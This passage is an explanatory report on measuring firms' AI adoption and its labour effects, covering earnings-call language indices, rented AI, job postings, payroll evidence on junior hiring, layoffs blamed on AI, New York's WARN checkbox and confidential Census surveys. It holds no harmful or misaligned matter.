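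Two years earlier, Bass, Dueholm and colleagues (2024), in *AI Hype or Reality?*, found that the surge in AI talk after ChatGPT didn't come with a similar rise in capital or research spending. Aakash Kalyani worked on both studies. The results are compatible because AI-positive companies' investment grew more slowly than other companies' in 2023 and overtook it only later.

Soto (2025), in *Research in Commotion*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, tried to separate substance from buzzwords. Soto's AIR index (short for AI research and development) measures how closely the language of an earnings call resembles recent computer science research. A model converts each passage of the call into a list of 384 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the abstracts of the most cited computer science papers of the previous three years and averages them.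 The index is the average similarity between the two:

AIR = (1/*R*) × Σ cos(passage, research)

Here *R* is the number of passages. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

Among 4,589 companies, a sharp rise in the index was followed by faster growth in capital spending for about a year. The index was also linked to a higher company value, while a simple count of the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" had no significant link to value. Soto found the same patterns in data ending in 2015, long before ChatGPT. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index raised the share price by 0.24% in a day, close to Li's figure, and the gain also faded within two or three months.

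The index favors companies that make AI. Its highest-scoring passages include one from Nvidia on language models and one from Cerence, which makes AI software for cars. A description by Calloway's chief executive of an assistant that drafts letters would sound nothing like a research paper. This bias toward AI makers may be why Soto found no significant effect on productivity or employment, since gains in either would appear mostly at companies that use AI.

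Rice and Guerrini, whose panel covers 13,331 listed companies worldwide, count a company as using AI no matter who built the tools. Over the whole period, employment growth was 1.4 percentage points a year slower after adoption, and 2.7 points slower when they kept only the labels that the model was at least 90% confident about. This suggests that companies' claims to use AI aren't empty, since clearer claims shouldn't otherwise go with a larger change in employment. But the stricter test leaves only 633 of their 1,296 matched pairs, and companies planning layoffs may also make the clearest claims.

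The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024), a research summary on Columbia Law School's website, reports that companies with more AI-skilled employees are more likely to disclose AI use. A company that hires its specialists first and discloses its AI use once the system works is being honest, but its disclosure wouldn't predict later AI hiring. The companies that disclosed AI use also grew faster afterward in sales, employment and investment, but they were larger and more highly valued to begin with, so many of them might have grown faster anyway.

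### Why the results differ

| Study | Companies | Talk | Action | Does talk go with action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 721 in the US, outside technology | AI work inside the company | AI staff | Across companies, but not within them |
| Ju | Listed US companies, ranked among peers | AI investments already made | AI staff | Hardly |
| Wen and Guo | Listed in China, outside finance | AI terms times an exaggeration score | Patents, AI assets, technical pay | No |
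| San Francisco Fed | Listed in the US | Positive sentences about AI | Capital and research spending | Yes, mainly at four giants |
| Soto | 4,589 listed companies | Similarity to computer science research | Capital spending | Yes, for about a year |
| Rice and Guerrini | 13,331 listed worldwide | Current use, two quarters in a row | Employment and revenue | Yes for employment |

Much of the disagreement comes from which companies the researchers included and how they weighted them. The San Francisco Fed adds up dollars, so four companies can determine the result. Li weights every company equally and leaves out the information and technology industries, which include most of the data center builders. AI talk can therefore accompany a historic investment boom and still predict nothing about a typical manufacturer.

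The result also depends on the period studied. Rice and Guerrini found that after ChatGPT's release in 2022, revenue per employee grew 1.6 percentage points a year faster at adopters than at similar companies. Before that, it grew about 1.4 points a year more slowly at adopters. Averaged over both periods, the difference is close to zero.

The researchers also measured different kinds of action. The main objection to the studies that found a gap between companies' AI claims and their actions is that a company can use AI heavily without hiring a specialist, filing a patent or buying a server.

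### Companies that rent their AI

Most companies don't build AI. In a follow-up to their survey of finance chiefs, Baslandze and colleagues asked 183 of them how their companies would divide their AI spending in 2026:

| Share of AI spending | Small companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, services and training | 64% | 55% |
| Developing or customizing their own systems | 24% | 31% |
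| Hardware | 7% | 13% |

Subscriptions are an operating expense, so they don't appear in capital spending. Another version of the paper, by Baslandze, McClure and colleagues, describes AI adoption as mostly "renting intangible capital".

Companies' AI budgets are also small. The median large company expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026, and the median small one $12,500. If that large company put the average 31% into its own systems, it would have $93,000, which wouldn't pay an experienced AI engineer for a year. The small company would have $3,000. Both could use AI every day and describe that use accurately to investors without employing an AI specialist.

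Calloway is in this position. It rents an assistant that most of its claims handlers use, and it has no AI specialists. If its chief executive talks about AI more than most of his peers, Barrios and colleagues' method would label Calloway an AI washer, and Ju's would give it a gap of up to nine places. A competitor with ten machine learning engineers on a project that never leaves the laboratory would appear honest.

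Li's filter is meant to prevent this by discarding remarks about outside suppliers' AI, but it keeps a remark if the speaker doesn't mention a supplier. For example, "We are using AI in claims and training our people to work with it" could pass the filter, even though Calloway built no AI of its own.

The error could be large. Suppose 100 companies make equally impressive claims about AI. Thirty have built their own systems, 50 rent AI and use it heavily, and 20 don't use it. A researcher who looks for specialists would count 70 companies as apparent washers, including the 50 that rent AI and whose claims are true.

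The error has probably grown, because renting AI has become much easier since late 2022. Rice and Guerrini found that in 2015 about 80% of the companies reporting AI use talked only about products or features for customers. By the end of 2025, 46% talked about both products and internal tools, and about 20% talked only about internal tools. A company that sells an AI product usually needs engineers to build it, but one that wants help with paperwork can buy a subscription. Some of the weakening Li found after 2019 may therefore reflect more renting rather than more exaggeration. Renting can't easily explain all of it, since that period includes three years before ChatGPT.

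Capital spending figures also leave out AI that companies rent. *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* (Ngo and Waddell, 2026) reports on a June survey of more than 250 companies in the Richmond Fed's region, which runs from Maryland to South Carolina. Of these companies, 83% used AI in at least one formal business operation. Yet among those whose capital spending had grown, 40% had put none of it into AI and another 30% had put in less than a tenth.

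The objection doesn't justify every company's AI claims. It can't easily explain why executives talk more about AI in the week before a share sale, or why companies talk more about it when the chief executive's wealth depends heavily on the share price. Renting AI also supports only the claim that a company uses it, not claims about how much it gains. Calloway's handlers use the assistant, but the company's chief executive promised double-digit gains when output per employee had risen by 3%. Neither a count of specialists nor a perfect count of users would reveal that kind of exaggeration.

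A forecaster therefore shouldn't lower an estimate of AI adoption because companies' talk about AI has grown faster than their hiring of AI specialists. That gap is more useful for judging which companies are building their own AI. To measure rented AI, researchers would need to know what companies spend on subscriptions, which most include in general operating costs. Even subscription spending would miss some of the work companies put into AI. A computer services company in South Carolina told Ngo and Waddell that its license costs were small and that its reported AI spending didn't reflect the significant time it was putting into building its own tools.

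## Job postings and payroll records

Forecasters use job postings in two ways. They take advertisements that ask for AI skills as a sign that a company is adopting AI, and a fall in advertisements for work that AI could do as a sign that AI is replacing people. The second signal can reveal adoption that the first misses, because a company that rents its AI may never advertise for an AI specialist but may advertise for fewer claims handlers. Researchers can then use payroll records to check whether fewer advertisements meant fewer jobs.

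### How an advertisement becomes data

Data firms such as Lightcast use software to copy advertisements from job boards and company websites. Suppose a company called Calloway wants to hire a claims handler. It posts the vacancy on its own website and two job boards, and a recruitment agency posts a fourth copy without naming Calloway. When advertisements posted within a few weeks of each other have the same title, employer and location, the software keeps only one. It would merge Calloway's three copies but probably count the agency's as a separate vacancy. It can also undercount, since it counts an advertisement for "claims handlers" once even if Calloway wants to hire five.

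The software then picks out the skills in the text and assigns the job to a standard occupation. A sentence such as "Calloway is an AI-driven company" describes the employer, not the job, but crude software may still record AI as a required skill. Finally, the data firm matches employers' names to a list of companies, so that "Calloway" and "Calloway Claims Inc." count as one company. The agency's anonymous copy has no employer name to match, so it drops out of any company-level analysis.

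Job-posting data omit vacancies that never go online, such as a restaurant job advertised on a handwritten sign or a post that a manager gives to a former colleague. Coverage also changes over time. If a data firm adds a large job board, the number of postings in its data jumps even if employers aren't trying to hire more people. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing occupations within the same month, as long as the new board covers those occupations about equally.

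### Advertisements that ask for AI skills

*Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024) introduced a widely used method for measuring a company's investment in AI from its job advertisements. Tania Babina and colleagues scored each skill by how often advertisements that ask for it also mention a core AI term such as machine learning, rather than writing their own list of AI skills. If 1,000 advertisements ask for a certain programming tool and 700 of them also mention a core term, the tool scores 0.7. If 100,000 ask for spreadsheets and 500 of them mention a core term, spreadsheets score 0.005. An advertisement counts as an AI job if the average score of its skills is high enough. The measure of investment is the share of AI jobs among the company's advertisements.

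This method can identify an AI job even when the posting never mentions AI, and researchers can recalculate the scores as the vocabulary changes. But it mostly finds companies that hire people to build AI.

### Who else reads a job advertisement

A job posting is harder to fake than a remark on an earnings call, because a company that advertises for a machine learning engineer only to impress investors still has to deal with the applications. Companies also have a reason to describe jobs exactly, since vague postings attract unsuitable applicants.

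Employers also have a reason not to be specific in job postings, because competitors can read them. If Calloway advertised for someone "to automate the review of medical claims", its competitors and its own claims handlers would learn which task it was working on. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that companies under more technological pressure disclose more about the skills they require. For these companies, finding the right applicants seems to matter more than secrecy.

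Companies under pressure may name AI in more job postings without hiring more people to build it, which is a problem for anyone who uses postings to measure adoption. Suppose 100 companies each hire one engineer a year to build AI. If 40 of them name machine learning in the posting one year and 60 do so the next, a researcher would record a 50% rise in AI hiring, although hiring had not changed. Ju found that the same kind of pressure makes companies talk more about AI, so postings and earnings calls may overstate adoption at the same time and for the same reason.

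Some job postings are not for real vacancies. A company may want to collect résumés for later, look as if it is growing, or hold a formal search when the manager has already chosen someone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payroll records, cites research by Wiles and Horton suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs, with less intention of filling them.

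Outsiders can't directly count job advertisements that have no vacancy behind them. A researcher with payroll data could check which advertisements led to a hire, but the rest would include honest searches that failed, so their share would only be an upper limit on the share that were empty. Empty advertisements wouldn't distort the trend in postings unless their share changed. Suppose postings for an occupation fall from 1,000 to 900 while the empty share rises from 20% to 30%. Real vacancies then fall from 800 to 630, or 21%, while postings fall only 10%. A growing number of empty advertisements could therefore hide part of a decline in hiring, but it can't explain why postings have fallen.

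### Junior hiring at companies that adopt AI

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used résumés and postings covering nearly 62 million workers at 285,000 US companies. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. Junior employment fell at adopters relative to other companies, while senior employment kept rising. Adopters mainly slowed their hiring of juniors rather than dismissing more of them.

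Brynjolfsson and colleagues list four difficulties with comparisons of this kind:

- Companies choose whether to adopt. A company that hired too many people in 2021 and needs to cut costs may advertise for an AI specialist and freeze junior hiring, without the first causing the second.
- Postings misclassify companies. Suppose AI cuts junior employment by 10% wherever companies use it, and 30% of the supposed non-adopters rent it. Junior employment then falls by 3% in the comparison group, and the researcher measures an effect of 7 points instead of 10.
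- A company may stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI next year. The fall then begins before the date on which the researcher thinks adoption happened.
- Adopters affect the other companies. Juniors whom they turn away may find jobs at non-adopters, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the number of jobs lost.

### What US payrolls show

A company can't easily change its payroll to influence outsiders, because its employees would notice if it paid the wrong people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues obtained anonymous records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ over 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of client companies, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure, a rating of how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to language models.

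Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed groups had kept pace with the others, their employment would be at 110% of its November 2022 level instead of 89%, a shortfall of 19%. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

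Almost half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, so the gap doesn't mean that AI has eliminated 19% of young workers' jobs in exposed occupations. Moving between occupations also counts twice, because it lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. If there are 100 young workers in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and five who would have taken exposed jobs take other ones instead, the counts become 95 and 105. That is a shortfall of nearly 10%, although the total number of jobs hasn't changed.

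The gap came from hiring. The rate at which young people left their jobs fell in both more and less exposed occupations, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed ones. Base pay followed much the same trend in both groups.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's records of Claude use, which distinguish handing a task over to the AI from working on it together. Among the youngest workers, employment fell by about 10 points more for each standard deviation that an occupation's AI use leaned toward handing tasks over. Working on tasks with the AI had no such link to employment. This is probably the best evidence that AI plays some part in the decline, because a general slump in office jobs wouldn't obviously follow that distinction.

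ADP's payroll clients are larger than the average company, and a fixed set of companies leaves out those that closed or started up. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample and were filled in where possible from the same worker's records in other months. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large household survey, and the survey's gap could be zero given the margin of error. Applying the 19% to the whole country would therefore probably exaggerate the effect.

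### Interest rates, overhiring and education

The gap may also have causes other than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the first version of the payroll study drew immediate criticism, and that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve began raising in March 2022. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that Lightcast's postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. They argue that this hiring freeze caused the later fall in employment, because companies were no longer replacing everyone who left.

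Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table shows how many percentage points slower employment growth was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjusted for | Companies followed since 2018 | Companies followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
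| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make little difference, but the sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

The researchers also argue that interest rates can't explain why the gap kept growing after rates had stabilized and then fallen. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a single cut in hiring in 2022 could still be lowering employment in 2026. Suppose a company has 100 young employees, 25 of whom leave or grow too old for the group each year, and it replaces them all. In the spring of 2022 it cuts hiring to 20 a year and keeps it there. It has 95 young employees in the spring of 2023, then about 91, 88 and 86 in the next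 three springs, and the number keeps falling toward 80. The payroll gap has also grown a little more slowly of late, as this example would predict, though 4 points in the 11 months to June 2026 is still a lot.

That explanation works only if hiring stayed low after the original cause faded. The payroll records also show that the gap in hiring rates between more and less exposed young workers opened after 2022, later than the peak in postings. A fall in postings for exposed jobs is relevant here only if postings for other jobs fell less.

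Others blame overhiring during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment in the most exposed rose about 13 points by mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and has since fallen about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. The end of the hiring boom explains why the decline began before ChatGPT, but not why it continued so far below the starting point.

Education is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Adjusting for it cuts the gap by about half among the companies followed since 2018 and by more than two-thirds among those followed since 2021. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed jobs. Perhaps employers have become less willing to hire recent graduates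 for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed ones.

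### France and Canada

French administrative records show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations, a drop of about 75,000 hires a year, and by 7.5% in the least exposed (Costa, *IA générative*, 2026). The gap shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

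Fewer young people also left their jobs. Endings of permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. A group of employers that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77, so its young workforce would shrink by five a year, not 28. The French figures therefore aren't comparable with the 19% from ADP, which measures employment, not hiring. Some of the fall in departures may result directly from the fall in hiring, because new employees are often the most likely to leave.

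Bergeaud and colleagues also linked these records to a Banque de France survey of companies' AI use. Total employment at companies that reported intensive use didn't differ significantly from that at other companies. This suggests that AI has so far had little effect on companies' total headcount, which is consistent with Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that employment fell only among juniors.

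The Canadian evidence is weaker. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Mehdi and Frenette warn that some of the trends began before AI was widely available, and that the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population changes or trade tensions with the US could explain more recent ones. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* covers a later Statistics Canada study that also cast doubt on AI's role.

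Economists at the Bank of Canada found that since 2019, unemployed people have had increasing difficulty getting jobs highly exposed to AI, while workers in more and less exposed jobs have left or lost them at similar rates. This comparison can't isolate the effect of generative AI, though, because it includes the pandemic and starts three years before ChatGPT.

### Where postings and payrolls agree

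Job postings and payroll records both indicate that the change has come through hiring. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, several researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022.

Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in early-career hiring to blame on AI, and their choice of data seems to matter. In *The Broken Ladder*, the subject of HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, Lambert and Schindler used 407 million job postings and 243 million records of new hires from four English-speaking countries, covering 2017 to 2025. An occupation's exposure to AI and its suitability for remote work each strongly predicted a fall in early-career hiring when considered alone. When the researchers considered both together, the effect of remote work remained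 and the effect of AI largely disappeared. Remote work may have this effect because new employees are harder to train from a distance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of juniors among new hires. They suspect that differences in the data explain the conflicting results. Lambert and Schindler used postings and online professional profiles and identified juniors by the seniority of the role, whereas the payroll study used age. A 24-year-old in a senior role would count as junior only in the payroll study. Remote work and AI exposure also overlap so much that small differences in the data can change which one appears to explain the decline.

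Forecasters can be more confident that companies are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI than they can be about why. Reduced hiring is easy to overlook. When Calloway left 20 vacancies unfilled, it posted fewer job advertisements and its payroll shrank, but it had no layoff to announce.

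## Layoffs blamed on AI

Companies that announce layoffs must explain them to staff, investors, reporters and sometimes a state labor department. In 2026 employers blamed AI for about a fifth of the job cuts they announced in the US. But in the first year that New York State asked employers on an official form whether automation had contributed to a mass layoff, none said yes.

### How Challenger counts job cuts

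Challenger, Gray & Christmas is a Chicago company that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts announced by US-based employers and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. The list of reasons changes with the news. The company's *Challenger Report* (2025), published that December, lists the federal government's cost-cutting drive, known as DOGE, as the leading reason, with 293,753 cuts. AI has had its own category since 2023. Nobody verifies the reasons, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) warns that the count is not an independent measure of what drove each cut.

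Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts from January through November 2026, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. That was 21% of all announced cuts. In the same months of 2025, they cited it for 54,694, or about 5%. The number of cuts blamed on AI rose 2.6-fold, but their share rose more than fourfold because total cuts fell from 1,170,821 to 692,510, as Blumenfeld (2026) shows in *Challenger Report*. More than half of that fall came from government. The number is therefore a better measure than the share of whether employers are blaming AI more often.

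The number varies widely from month to month, though. Employers blamed AI for about 16,000 job cuts a month from January to July 2026 and about 2,900 a month from August to October. In November they blamed it for 20,992, more than 16 times October's figure, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of Challenger's data. A full year at October's rate would total fewer than 16,000 cuts, while a year at November's rate would total about 252,000.

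Procter & Gamble may have caused much of the November jump. That month it said it would use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's, the November count includes many cuts that will be spread over about four years.

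Announced cuts are a small share of all layoffs. In recent years the Bureau of Labor Statistics has usually counted between 1.5 and 2 million layoffs and discharges a month. Challenger's count averaged about 63,000 a month in 2026. About 13,000 of those were blamed on AI, less than 1% of the Bureau's count. Challenger's count also doesn't track the monthly change in employment, which depends on hiring and on people leaving as well. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November, while total US employment fell by 6,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

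### New York's checkbox

In New York, employers must usually file a WARN notice 90 days before a mass layoff. In March 2025 the state's labor department added a checkbox to the form. Employers tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoff, and then name the technology.

Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that after almost a year, New York had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and no employer had blamed AI. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that this was still true in May. Giella repeated the first-year result in December and mentioned no later filing that cited AI.

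AI accounted for 4.5% of the job cuts announced across the US in 2025, according to Challenger. If New York's employers blamed AI at that rate, about seven of the 162 would be expected to tick the box, and the probability that none would is below one in a thousand. But the 4.5% is a share of jobs, and a few large companies may account for most of them. If only 1% of employers blame AI, the probability that none of the 162 would tick the box is about 20%. The lack of ticks is therefore good evidence that very few employers were willing to tick the box, but it doesn't show how many had reason to.

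### Why employers left it blank

The form covers only large layoffs in one state. According to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, New York employers with at least 50 full-time workers must file if they lay off 25 people who make up a third of a site's workforce, or 250 people in total. Molly Kinder, who co-chairs the governor's commission on the future of work, said that if AI does displace office workers, their jobs could disappear one or two at a time (LaMantia, 2026, *State warns AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women*). Layoffs too small to require a notice include those of 12 nurses at a Bronx hospital in 2026, which their union blamed on AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026).

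Most of the cuts that employers have blamed on AI also came after New York's first year had ended, and some of the best-known were at companies based in California, such as Block and Snap. But coverage can't be the whole explanation, because Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley did file. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) points out that all three have discussed adopting AI.

The question is also vague. National Law Review notes that the state never amended the WARN statute itself, so employers may wonder whether they have to answer. Lawyers disagree on this, since *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) calls the checkbox mandatory. Employers may also wonder what counts as automation, and whether AI has to be the only cause or one of several. Suppose Calloway had dismissed 30 claims handlers after losing a client, and its finance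 chief thought the company would have kept ten of them without the AI assistant. One lawyer could advise her to tick the box and another to leave it blank. Vagueness can explain why employers with mixed motives leave the box blank, but not why a company that openly credits AI would do so.

Employers also risk their reputations by ticking the checkbox. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) predicted this obstacle two months before the checkbox appeared. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells layoff software, warned of "real reputational risk" in an interview republished as Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). An employer that names the software gets no benefit from doing so and gives unions and reporters an official document to quote.

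Legal risk seems to matter less, because some companies blame AI in documents that investors can sue over. Oracle let about 21,000 people go in a year and wrote in its annual report that deploying AI had led to reductions in its workforce, according to Tech.co's *These Companies Have Already Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026*. Investors, the main readers of an annual report, may welcome that news, whereas New York's layoff notices are read by state officials and the workers losing their jobs.

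In early 2024, UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, said that new technologies including AI had helped make the largest layoffs in the company's history possible. She gave the example of salespeople who no longer needed pricing experts to write a proposal. But according to Fortune (2024), a spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers.

### Do investors reward the AI explanation?

Blaming AI may help a company's share price. Martha Gimbel, who directs the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, argues in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) that chief executives would rather tell shareholders the company is preparing for a changing world than admit they mismanaged the past few years. The consultancy Oxford Economics suspects that some companies are blaming AI to present layoffs caused by past overhiring as good news.

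The best-known price reaction is Block's. On February 26, 2026, the payments company said it would cut 40% of its staff because AI had changed how it could work, and its shares rose more than 20% before trading opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). But investors learned several things at once. Block was due to report its quarterly results that same evening (Fortune, 2026), and a staff cut that large saves a great deal of money whatever the reason. Nobody can tell from this one jump how much of the gain came from the mention of AI.

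Wider evidence is mixed. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) contrasts early reports that layoffs raised share prices with a later study in which 56% of companies that had announced job cuts saw their shares fall over the following months. Both can be true because a price can jump on the day of an announcement and fall later, as Li found with AI talk on earnings calls. The 56% figure is also not far from the rough half one would expect if layoffs made no difference and the market was flat. To measure how blaming AI affects share prices, researchers would need to compare layoffs of similar size with different stated reasons, adjusting for movements in the whole market.

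Executives may believe they will be rewarded for blaming layoffs on AI, even if the reward is small. *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing" in layoffs as well as some real displacement, and that he didn't know the proportions. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) overstates this, saying he acknowledged that technology executives do it frequently. Altman is well placed to hear why his customers cut jobs, but he also has a reason to play down the damage his products do, so his remark is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

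### Cutting before AI can do the work

An executive can sincerely blame layoffs on AI before it has replaced anybody. Zillman (2026), in *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*, reports that the research firm Forrester's definition of AI washing includes layoffs made in premature anticipation of AI gains. Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 must rest on a forecast. Such anticipation would also help explain why nine in ten executives in the four-country survey saw no effect of AI on employment so far, while expecting cuts over the next three years.

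Because some companies cut jobs in anticipation of AI, the Challenger count partly records what executives expect AI to do. If AI falls short and a company rehires, its cuts stay in the count. Anticipation does less to explain why no employer in New York ticked the box for AI, because one that dismissed people to make way for AI could reasonably have ticked it.

### Block and Amazon

Block attributed its cuts to AI. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, told staff that the company was not in trouble and that AI tools, combined with smaller and flatter teams, had made a new way of working possible, according to Fox 5 NY's *Block layoffs*. Three weeks earlier, Fortune had reported on layoffs of up to 10% as part of an efficiency push, and Block had been reorganizing its staff since 2024. *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026), which covered Dorsey's reasoning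 in April, also presented AI as the cause. The earlier efficiency push doesn't prove that Dorsey was exaggerating, since AI could have turned a 10% cut into a 40% one. But some of the jobs would probably have been cut anyway, and the Challenger count can't record layoffs as only partly due to AI.

The economist Anton Korinek told Fortune (2026) that Block's layoffs might start a trend, with competition pushing other companies to follow. Snap cut about 16% of its staff in April and cited AI. By autumn, hardly any employers were blaming AI for layoffs, but more did in November.

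In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to staff that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce. But when Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October, he blamed culture and too many layers of management. In January 2026 the company announced another 16,000 cuts, and soon afterward it told investors that it expected capital spending of more than $200 billion that year, up 60%, largely to build data centers.

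Jassy's explanation may be true. Amazon had grown very fast, and many companies that hired heavily in the pandemic have since cut back. But Zillman describes a company looking for savings anywhere it can to pay for AI. In that case, spending on AI would have led to layoffs even though AI did none of the work of the people who lost their jobs. An employment forecaster would still need to count those losses, but they wouldn't be evidence about AI's productivity.

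### Would the national data show it?

The Yale Budget Lab looked for AI's effects in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. If AI were displacing many workers, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast as people leave jobs exposed to AI, and those who lost such jobs should be taking longer to find work. The lab found neither in data through March 2026. The occupational mix has changed since ChatGPT appeared, but not fast enough to indicate a major disruption.

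That result is hard to square with claims of mass replacement, but it is little help in judging whether the 142,393 attributions are honest. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so even if AI had caused all of those cuts and everyone affected had moved to a new occupation, the occupational mix would have shifted by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The lab's measure is also unlikely to pick up much of the fall in junior hiring that the payroll records show, because a graduate who never got a job exposed to AI has no previous occupation to lose.

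### From attributions to job losses

To estimate the jobs lost to AI from the Challenger count of 142,393 cuts blamed on AI, a forecaster needs to know what share of those cuts AI caused and what share of all AI job losses employers announce and blame on AI. The estimate is the count multiplied by the first share and divided by the second. Nobody knows either share, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on them.

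| Share of blamed cuts that AI caused | If employers announce and blame half of AI's job losses | If they announce and blame a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 228,000 | 1,139,000 |
| 20% | 57,000 | 285,000 |

The count includes cuts that would have happened anyway, and it leaves out Calloway's unfilled vacancies, small layoffs and any AI-related cuts that employers attributed to other causes, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

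The trend in layoffs blamed on AI is not much more reliable, because companies can blame AI more often without AI replacing more people. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, observed that consumer goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were citing AI in November. They may have found more work for AI to do or noticed how investors reacted to Block's announcement.

Forecasters can learn more from individual announcements, which identify the company and sometimes the jobs and the date. If Procter & Gamble has a quarter fewer product-supply workers by 2030 and its output has not fallen, the company will have had good reason to announce the cuts. If it rehires or sells the factories, the 2026 count will have been too high.

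## Confidential reports, developers' usage data and leaks

In the first year that New York's mass-layoff notices included a checkbox for automation, none of the 162 employers that filed notices ticked it. During that year, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2% of US companies told the Census Bureau in confidence that AI had reduced their employment. If New York's employers had been as willing to blame AI publicly as companies were in confidence, there would have been about a 4% chance that none of the 162 ticked the box. The chance should have been even lower, because all 162 had just cut jobs. But the survey can also include jobs that companies left unfilled, while the form covers only layoffs.

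An executive who reports confidentially needn't fear how investors, unions, competitors and reporters will react, but she knows no more than she did before and is no less optimistic. The finance chiefs in the CFO Survey answered in confidence and still reported productivity gains two to three times as large as their own revenue and employment figures implied. Companies also still choose whether to take part. Outsiders may be less able to rely on a confidential answer than a public one, because an executive risks a lawsuit if she invents a figure on an earnings call but risks very little if she invents one on a voluntary survey.

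### Answers protected by statistical law

Title 13 of the US Code allows the Census Bureau to use companies' answers only for statistics. A Bureau employee who reveals an answer can go to prison for up to five years. Calloway's finance chief therefore has good reason to believe that no union or competitor will see her BTOS form.

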